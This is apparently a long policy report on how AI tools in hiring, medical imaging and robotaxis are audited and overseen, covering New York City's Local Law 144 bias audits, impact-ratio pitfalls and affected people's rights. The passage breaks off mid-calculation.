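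The order's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race or sex to even them out. This is a real risk where employers lack good evidence that their criteria predict performance. But the law already allows a test with unequal results if the employer can justify it, and a careful employer should justify a ranking tool anyway.

When the EEOC investigates an employer's use of AI in hiring, it can ask for the employer's figures, but it has largely stopped doing so for the form of discrimination that a ranking tool is most likely to cause. In practice, this makes the data harder to get, because a private applicant usually has to find a lawyer and get a lawsuit past its early stages before a court makes the employer produce it.

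### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of hiring tools to report serious incidents to the national authority once the high-risk rules apply to those tools in December 2027. A developer must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within ten days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a tool that ranks applicants can qualify. An employer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the developer and the authority.

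The developer must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. That condition would have mattered in a case like the school buses, where Waymo replaced the faulty software before filing a recall. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, which can include taking the product off the market.

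Developers of most medical AI will report injuries under EU medical device law, which has deadlines similar to those in the EU AI Act. They will use Article 73 of the Act only to report breaches of fundamental rights. Robotaxis fall under vehicle rules.

Incident reporting is weak in hiring because it depends on someone noticing the harm. The developer's 15 days to report start only when it learns of the incident, and it must report only if there is a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. An employer that never compares its selection rates between groups will have no incidents to report to the developer.

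### The three fields compared

The table describes the position in the United States.

| | Robotaxis | Medical software | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the harm | Road users, police and the company | Clinicians, if they trace an error back to the software | The employer, if it compares groups |
| What the regulator holds | Crash reports, and other data it asks for | Reports of suspected harm, seldom local error rates | Usually nothing until someone complains |
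| Who can stop use quickly | The company, or a state that issues permits | The hospital or developer, with the FDA able to order a recall | The employer, or sometimes a court |

Driving does best on all three counts, largely because people can see a crash and record when it happened. When a scan tool misses a few more bleeds or a ranking tool shortlists fewer women, the harm appears as a change in a rate, and individual cases may not alarm anyone. To catch such changes, regulators would need the rates at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had reported an incident. Hospitals would have to do extra work to produce them. Employers that record applicants' sex and race could calculate selection rates quickly, but few are likely to volunteer them because of the risk of lawsuits.

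## What outside audits test, and what New York's hiring law showed

Employers rarely volunteer their selection rates, but a law can require them to hire an outside auditor and publish the figures. New York City has required this since July 2023 for some tools that screen job applicants. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others are breaking the law. Auditors of self-driving cars and medical software look at different evidence, but they also tend to depend on the cooperation of the companies they review.

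### What the auditor calculates

An auditor of a hiring tool works mainly from a table of past applicants. Each row gives one applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and either the tool's score or whether the applicant advanced. New York's rules do not require the auditor to examine the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

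The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The ranking tool in the earlier example shortlisted 60 of 500 men (12 per cent) and 36 of 500 women (7.2 per cent), so the women's impact ratio is 7.2 / 12 = 0.60. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires auditors to calculate this ratio for the sex and race categories that employers already use in federal reports, and for combinations of them, such as Black women.

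Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 treat it as a sign of possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths, or 0.8, of the rate for the group selected most often. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and it ignores the number of applicants. An employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60, which could easily be due to chance. An employer that selects 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.85, although chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

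Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity near the top. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers and 40 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

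### How pooling can hide a disparity

Small employers may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, so New York lets several employers that use the same tool combine their data. The combined figures can point in the wrong direction:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
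| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 182 of 500 (36.4%) | 1.30 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, but better in the pooled data. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because Employer A selects a much larger share of its applicants than Employer B does, and most of the women applied to Employer A. An auditor who saw only the pooled table would calculate an impact ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.77 for men, and might warn both employers about discrimination against men.

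The city's guidance makes this more likely than it needs to be. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) allows an employer to rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers in the pool need not be hiring for the same kind of job. A pool could therefore combine a warehouse that takes most applicants with a bank that takes one in fifty. The same thing can happen inside one large company that pools all its vacancies. An auditor who has the data can easily fix this by calculating the ratios separately for each employer and type of job.

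### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion, including at the screening stage. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law does not cover software that searches a database of CVs and invites people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants. If that software mostly invites men, the effect will not appear in any impact ratio.

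An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law.

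Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with a very poor impact ratio, although other laws still forbid discrimination. It sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit, the summary or the notice. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, for one violation a day at the top rate. They add that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so an employer can't reliably work out what ignoring the law would cost.

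### How an employer can place itself outside the law

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. One interviews everybody who scores above 80, so it needs an audit. The other gives its recruiters written instructions to weigh the score and their own reading of the CV equally. It can conclude that the law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh everything else. Its recruiters may follow the score anyway, as most people did in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but the employer can point to its instructions. It doesn't have to report this conclusion to anyone, and applicants have no formal way to challenge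 it.

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of them firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

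The 95 per cent of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the students had missed, and one used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

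Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but the published audits are probably a flattering sample. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of these decisions.

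The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the group concerned made up less than 2 per cent of the data. The city allows this, and in a pool of 1,000 applicants a ratio based on fewer than 20 people would be unreliable. But most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, which may never make up enough of any one employer's data to be included. Pooling data from several employers would help, provided the auditor also reported each employer separately.

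The study took place only a few months after enforcement began, and employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. Compliance may have improved since then, or may be different in shops and warehouses. Either way, it would still be unclear what an employer's silence means. The city could largely solve this by making every large employer file a yearly statement saying which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them, or that it uses none. Failing to file would then itself be a violation.

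### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 on how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, repeated one of the department's own reviews, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The misdirected calls matter because the department relied on complaints to find violations.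 In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so they were probably among the more cooperative.

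The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for staff, better reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to investigate why it got so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it mostly waited for complaints and three in four test calls were misrouted.

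Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

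More staff should help the department catch employers that publish flawed audits. To reach employers that say the law doesn't cover them, it would have to ask how recruiters use the scores. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it describes this power mainly in connection with consumer law. Even without a subpoena, officials can read employers' websites and ask questions.

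Other places have been slow to copy New York. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* reports that states have favoured disclosure rules because requirements such as bias audits have been hard to pass.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In New York, an independent auditor may not work for the employer or the developer, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors. The employer can choose and pay an auditor, or the developer can commission an audit for its customers to use. An auditor known for unwelcome findings may therefore struggle to find clients.

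The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

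A hiring auditor has less room to invent a measurement, since anyone with the same data would get the same ratio. But the choice of data can still produce a favorable result. New York lets an audit use data from a limited period or region if the summary explains why, and the choice of which employers to pool can change the result completely. If the city assigned auditors and collected the fees itself, it would remove some of the temptation to choose favorable data.

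### What a good impact ratio leaves out

The case for audits like New York's is that they make employers calculate a figure they might prefer not to know. If customers must publish that figure, a developer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 also has a commercial reason to fix it. Since the federal government has largely stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination in hiring, published audits may be the only way for outsiders to get such figures without a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues could not establish whether the law had reduced discrimination, because too few employers had published anything.

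The main objection is that the audit reports a ratio without testing whether the tool is any good. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 on a large enough sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might measure a skill the job requires. To find out, the auditor would need evidence of validity, meaning that people with higher scores do the job better. A New York audit does not require this evidence, though an employer sued over unequal results may need it.

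The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list this among the law's limitations in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company sells auditing software and would gain from broader requirements, but a tool that marks down everyone over 50 can indeed pass the current audit.

Disability is harder to add to an audit than age. Applicants often don't disclose a disability, and a single ratio for "disabled applicants" could hide the different problems that a person who stammers and a person who is blind would have with the same recorded interview. A more useful test would have people with particular disabilities try the tool before applicants use it. It would also include those who give up halfway, since someone who never finishes the interview gets no score and is left out of the auditor's table.

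### Safety cases and medical software

An auditor of a robotaxi company usually reviews a safety case by reading the documents, interviewing staff and checking whether evidence supports each claim, such as the claim that the company investigates every serious near miss. In 2025, Waymo had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its safety-case process and its remote assistance programme. Such a review covers much more than one ratio, and it can reveal that nobody is responsible for an important task. But the company hires the auditor, and it can have sound procedures for training remote assistants and still employ one who gives a wrong answer about a school bus.

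Medical software is easier to test independently because a tester can run several products on the same stored images. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight companies' products on about 1.2 million retinal images from a diabetic eye screening programme in London. The companies had no access to the human graders' answers. For disease that might need treatment, the products' sensitivity ranged from about 84 to 99 per cent. A hospital choosing between them would learn far more from that comparison than from each company's marketing material. However, the researchers had invited 25 companies, and the 17 that did not take part may have had weaker products, just as New York employers that don't publish their results may have worse ratios.

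In a 2023 *JAMA* article, American researchers and health officials proposed a national network of laboratories for this work. The Coalition for Health AI took up the idea, and some members of Congress objected that the large technology companies in the coalition could influence how smaller rivals are assessed. Developers do not have to use such a laboratory to get FDA clearance, and a laboratory's result would not replace a hospital's own test.

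### Testing the people who oversee the system

Auditors could also test the radiologist, recruiter or remote assistant who is supposed to catch the system's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this under the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they override them correctly.

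A checklist is cheap and works well for a stop button, which an auditor can press, but it works badly for automation bias. The Joint Research Centre warned recruiters and bankers about a biased model, and the doctors in the Pakistani trials had been trained. Both groups would have passed the checklist item on automation bias, yet bad advice still influenced them.

Comparing two ways of organising the review takes many more planted errors than the hundred or so needed to estimate a single hit rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 60 to 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly 350 planted errors under each arrangement. If half of the test cases contain an error, that makes 1,400 cases across both arrangements, or more than 90 hours of work at four minutes each. Researchers would also have to spread the cases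 over many reviewers, since one unusually careful recruiter could distort the result.

A developer with hundreds of customers can afford that, but a small employer can't. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have been for the Pakistani doctors.

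Dividing the work according to each party's resources would be safer. The developer would run the large experiment before selling the tool and report how much time and information reviewers had. Each operator would then plant a smaller number of errors among its own cases, and the auditor would check those results and the training records. Standards bodies would still have to decide what share of the errors reviewers must catch for a given use. Until they do, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

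## What patients, road users and job applicants can know and contest

Auditors study a tool's results for whole groups, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. People affected by an AI system can take part in oversight by learning that it was used, getting reasons, correcting wrong data, asking for human review, refusing the system, complaining, or acting through a representative. Job applicants formally have the most of these rights, though several don't take effect until 2027. Patients can do more about an insurer's refusal to pay than about software that reads their scans, and pedestrians have almost none of these rights as individuals.

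| Step | Job applicant | Patient | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI played a part | Illinois and New York City now, Colorado from January 2027, EU from December 2027 | Some US states, such as Texas | Can usually see that the car is a robotaxi |
| Getting reasons | EU in part, Colorado from January 2027 | From the doctor, or from an insurer that refuses to pay | Only through an investigation or lawsuit |
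| Correcting data | EU and California, Colorado from January 2027 | Can ask for changes to medical records | Nothing to correct |
| Human review | EU for automated decisions, Colorado where "commercially reasonable" | Second opinion, or an appeal against an insurer | None |
| Refusing | Rarely, without giving up the job | Can ask, but the hospital may have no alternative | None |
| Complaining | Discrimination or privacy agency | Hospital, insurer or regulator | Police, city or vehicle regulator |
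| Acting through others | Unions, works councils, non-profits | Family, doctors, patient groups | Cities, schools, emergency services |

### When a score counts as a decision

Applicants in Europe already have some rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human involvement as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

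The word "solely" lets an employer avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve whatever the tool suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

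Under this reasoning, a hiring score can also count as a decision if recruiters follow it closely enough. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Recruiters might come near that rate if they followed a ranking as closely as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did, but not if they ignored it as often as the European professionals ignored the models' grades. Only the employer knows how often its recruiters depart from the ranking, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the score counts as a decision.

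Hiring also differs from credit scoring because SCHUFA compiles scores on its own account and sells them to many lenders, while the developer of a hiring tool often processes applications on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would usually still have to answer the applicant.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the assessment and how they affected the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority,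 which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

### What the AI Act adds

Three provisions of the AI Act will give people further information about hiring tools:

- **Article 26(7)** requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace.
- **Article 26(11)** requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. This includes job applicants.
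- **Article 86** lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties in Article 26 start in December 2027. An applicant can hardly rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems.

Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice. This closes much of the gap that remained after SCHUFA. But the article entitles the applicant only to an explanation. Someone who learns that the tool marked them down for a two-year career break has no right under the AI Act to have the application reviewed. To challenge the decision, they would need to show that it counted as automated under the GDPR or that it was discriminatory.

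### Illinois, Colorado and California

In the United States, an applicant's rights depend heavily on the state, for example when recruiters see a tool's ranking, read the CVs near the top and choose whom to invite.

Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants that they use AI. An applicant who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state's human rights department. The department proposed detailed rules on these notices on 15 May 2026 (Illinois Department of Human Rights, *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)*, 2026) but withdrew them within weeks. The duty to notify applicants remains in force, though it is unclear what counts as sufficient notice (Seyfarth, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules*, 2026). An older Illinois law requires employers to get an applicant's consent before AI analyses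 a recorded video interview, but they don't have to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses.

Colorado will have a broader scheme for decisions made from 1 January 2027, under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's unusually strict AI Act, which had never taken effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new duties cover any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. They therefore cover the employer in the example, even though a recruiter makes the choice, whereas New York City's narrower notice rule might not.

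A Colorado employer must announce in advance that it uses an AI hiring tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and to explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can then find out the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has told the employer. They can correct factual errors but not "opinions, predictions, scores". If the tool misread a CV and recorded two years' experience instead of twelve, the applicant can have the number fixed, but they cannot demand a different score for the same facts.

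The law sets a demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output. They must also look at the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. A recruiter who only checks that the score was low would not meet this standard. However, employers have to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with 40,000 applicants could make a fair case that reviews are not commercially reasonable, while one with 40 would struggle to. The company with more applicants is also more likely to have relied on a tool to reject people.

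Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights, and must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before acting. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticises the law for having too many exemptions and not letting people sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the current budget year, based on an estimate that the law would require 0.4 of a full-time post. The duties apply for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for a statewide law that covers hiring, lending, housing and insurance.

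California's new privacy rules, by contrast, give people rights to notice, opt-out and access only for significant decisions made without human involvement, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. If the recruiters in the example meet this test, the employer does not have to give applicants any of the new notices. An employer that lets the tool reject people by itself must comply from 1 January 2027. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that the rules generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers.

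A covered employer must explain in advance what the tool is for, how it works, and how the employer would decide about someone who opts out, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But the employer can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. It can also refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer is the first to judge whether it meets these conditions, and the applicant has little evidence to dispute that judgement.

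Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that California offers people choices before a decision, while Colorado gives them rights after a bad outcome. Colorado's approach suits hiring better because few applicants would risk annoying an employer by opting out at the start, whereas a rejected applicant has less to lose by asking why.

A California law signed in September 2026 also restricts AI in firing and discipline, but it does not help job applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), employers may not rely solely on AI for these decisions. If they rely primarily on it, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employee must receive written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

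### Whether federal law will override the states

In Executive Order 14365, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's original act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that act, and in April 2026 a federal court paused its enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state. National Law Review reports that the replacement law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the algorithmic discrimination duties that xAI had challenged. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the pending case could still delay the replacement law's start in January.

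Congress could override state AI laws, but its drafts differ on how far to go. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House proposal that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". States could probably still enforce rules about what employers tell applicants. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. But the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) found that the most comprehensive federal draft would leave states in charge of AI in employment. None of these drafts has become law, so employers still have to follow the state rules.

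### The claim that applicant scores are consumer reports

Two job applicants are seeking similar rights under a 1970 law. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold AI, which supplies hiring software, gathers sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and secretly scores them from 0 to 5 for employers.

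The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can dispute an error, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, applicants could see them before a rejection became final, a right Colorado will not offer.

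Eightfold argues that it is a software company. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it says it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. The company has also said that its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. The source of the data is disputed, and it matters because a company that searches the internet for information about applicants looks much more like a credit bureau than one that scores the CV they submitted.

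The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the applicants' reading in 2024, when it said the act covered algorithmic scores used in hiring, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In, a technology jobs site. Courts can still reach the same conclusion. The case began in a California state court, and Eightfold moved it to federal court in March, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). The company filed its last brief supporting dismissal in July 2026, and there is no reported ruling yet.

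The applicants need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that its scores were biased. The act provides $100 to $1,000 in damages for each wilful violation. Mobley v. Workday, the other major American case against a supplier of hiring software, concerns discrimination. Kistler's own complaint, as quoted in the National Law Review, is that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

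### What patients learn about AI in their care

A patient whose scan goes through bleed-detection software may never hear about it. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment, with extra time in emergencies. California requires clinical messages written by generative AI to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Colorado's new law exempts most healthcare organisations and devices that the FDA oversees. Hospitals there will have to give patients only a general notice about advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. An applicant for a nursing job at a Colorado hospital will therefore have a stronger right to an explanation of an AI ranking than the hospital's patients will have to an explanation of an AI diagnosis.

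Europe has a similar gap. Articles 26(11) and 86 of the EU AI Act cover the uses in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. Software that reads scans generally falls under Annex I, so neither article applies to it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't usually help patients either, because it covers solely automated decisions and a radiologist usually makes the diagnosis.

A general notice is of little use to a patient being scanned for a suspected brain bleed. A line in the radiology report naming the software and its finding would be more useful. The patient could show it to another doctor, and a hospital investigating a late diagnosis could see immediately whether the software had missed the bleed.

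American patients can sometimes see an AI system's output because federal law gives them prompt access to their electronic records. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) asked 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth about software that predicts postpartum depression and recommends a mental health referral when the risk exceeds 30 per cent. Patients struggled to understand what the percentages meant or why there was a threshold. Some wanted to read the result before an appointment, while others wanted someone to explain it in person. Several feared that a high score could get child protective services involved.

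When the researchers asked about taking part in AI oversight, patients "expressed interest but uncertainty". The paper gives no numbers for how many felt this way, and 18 people considering one sensitive prediction cannot represent patients in general. Most of the 18 were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong or upsetting. One assumed that a result in the patient portal must be accurate for her. That is a reasonable assumption, but it means that access to the result does not by itself make her an overseer.

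### When an insurer uses an algorithm to deny care

Patients have clearer rights when an insurer refuses to pay. The insurer must give reasons, and the patient can appeal, often eventually to an independent reviewer. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide government-funded cover mainly to people over 65, must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency that oversees them said in 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions but may not end someone's care based on its prediction alone. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Other states, including Texas and Arizona, have passed similar limits.

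These rules again depend on what the human reviewer does. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A doctor who signs a denial in about a second has formally made a decision but cannot have considered the patient's circumstances.

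In the best-known lawsuit, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in Minnesota in November 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares patients with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used the tool's estimates to stop paying for nursing home care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

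In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The judge excused the families from first completing Medicare's long appeals process, and did not decide whether the allegations are true. The parties then disputed which internal documents UnitedHealth must hand over.

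A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase, because the company was also changing other parts of its process.

### Why pedestrians act through cities and schools

Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian has no practical way to opt out of robotaxis. The car has to detect everyone nearby to avoid hitting them, and avoiding robotaxis altogether in San Francisco would mean staying off the streets. An explanation of how the car responded to a particular pedestrian would come too late to matter, except after a crash.

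Local bodies can speak for many road users at once, and they often hold better evidence than any individual road user. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded about 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way. The state utilities commission, on which the city had no vote, nevertheless let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services that month. A 2017 state law similarly stops Texas cities from regulating self-driving cars, but Austin collects and publishes incident reports.

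The Austin school district had unusually good evidence from its bus cameras. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes that the district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and Waymo refused. He adds that Waymo could instead have used safety drivers, or used bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from buses. As far as he knew, it did neither.

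Waymo maintained that its cars had improved and had been better than human drivers around school buses from the start. Koopman disagrees and roughly estimates that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. Without published figures, neither claim is conclusive. Waymo had a reasonable argument against a complete pause, since its passengers would have travelled in other cars, and some human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Its argument against keeping its cars away from the buses was much weaker. Its December 2025 recall did not end the violations.

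The district could ask Waymo to stop but could not force it to. Koopman suggests that states adopt something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to suspend operations or avoid certain situations. The district's recordings would then be evidence that triggered these restrictions automatically. He also suggests that other districts consider bus cameras. In Atlanta, reports depended on someone happening to see a violation, and in Austin only 2 per cent of the human drivers caught by the cameras committed another violation.

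### How often people appeal, and what changes

The best figures come from health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed only 11.7 per cent of the requests that Medicare Advantage plans refused in 2023. Of those appeals, 81.7 per cent succeeded at least partly. For every 1,000 refusals, that makes:

1,000 × 0.117 = 117 appeals

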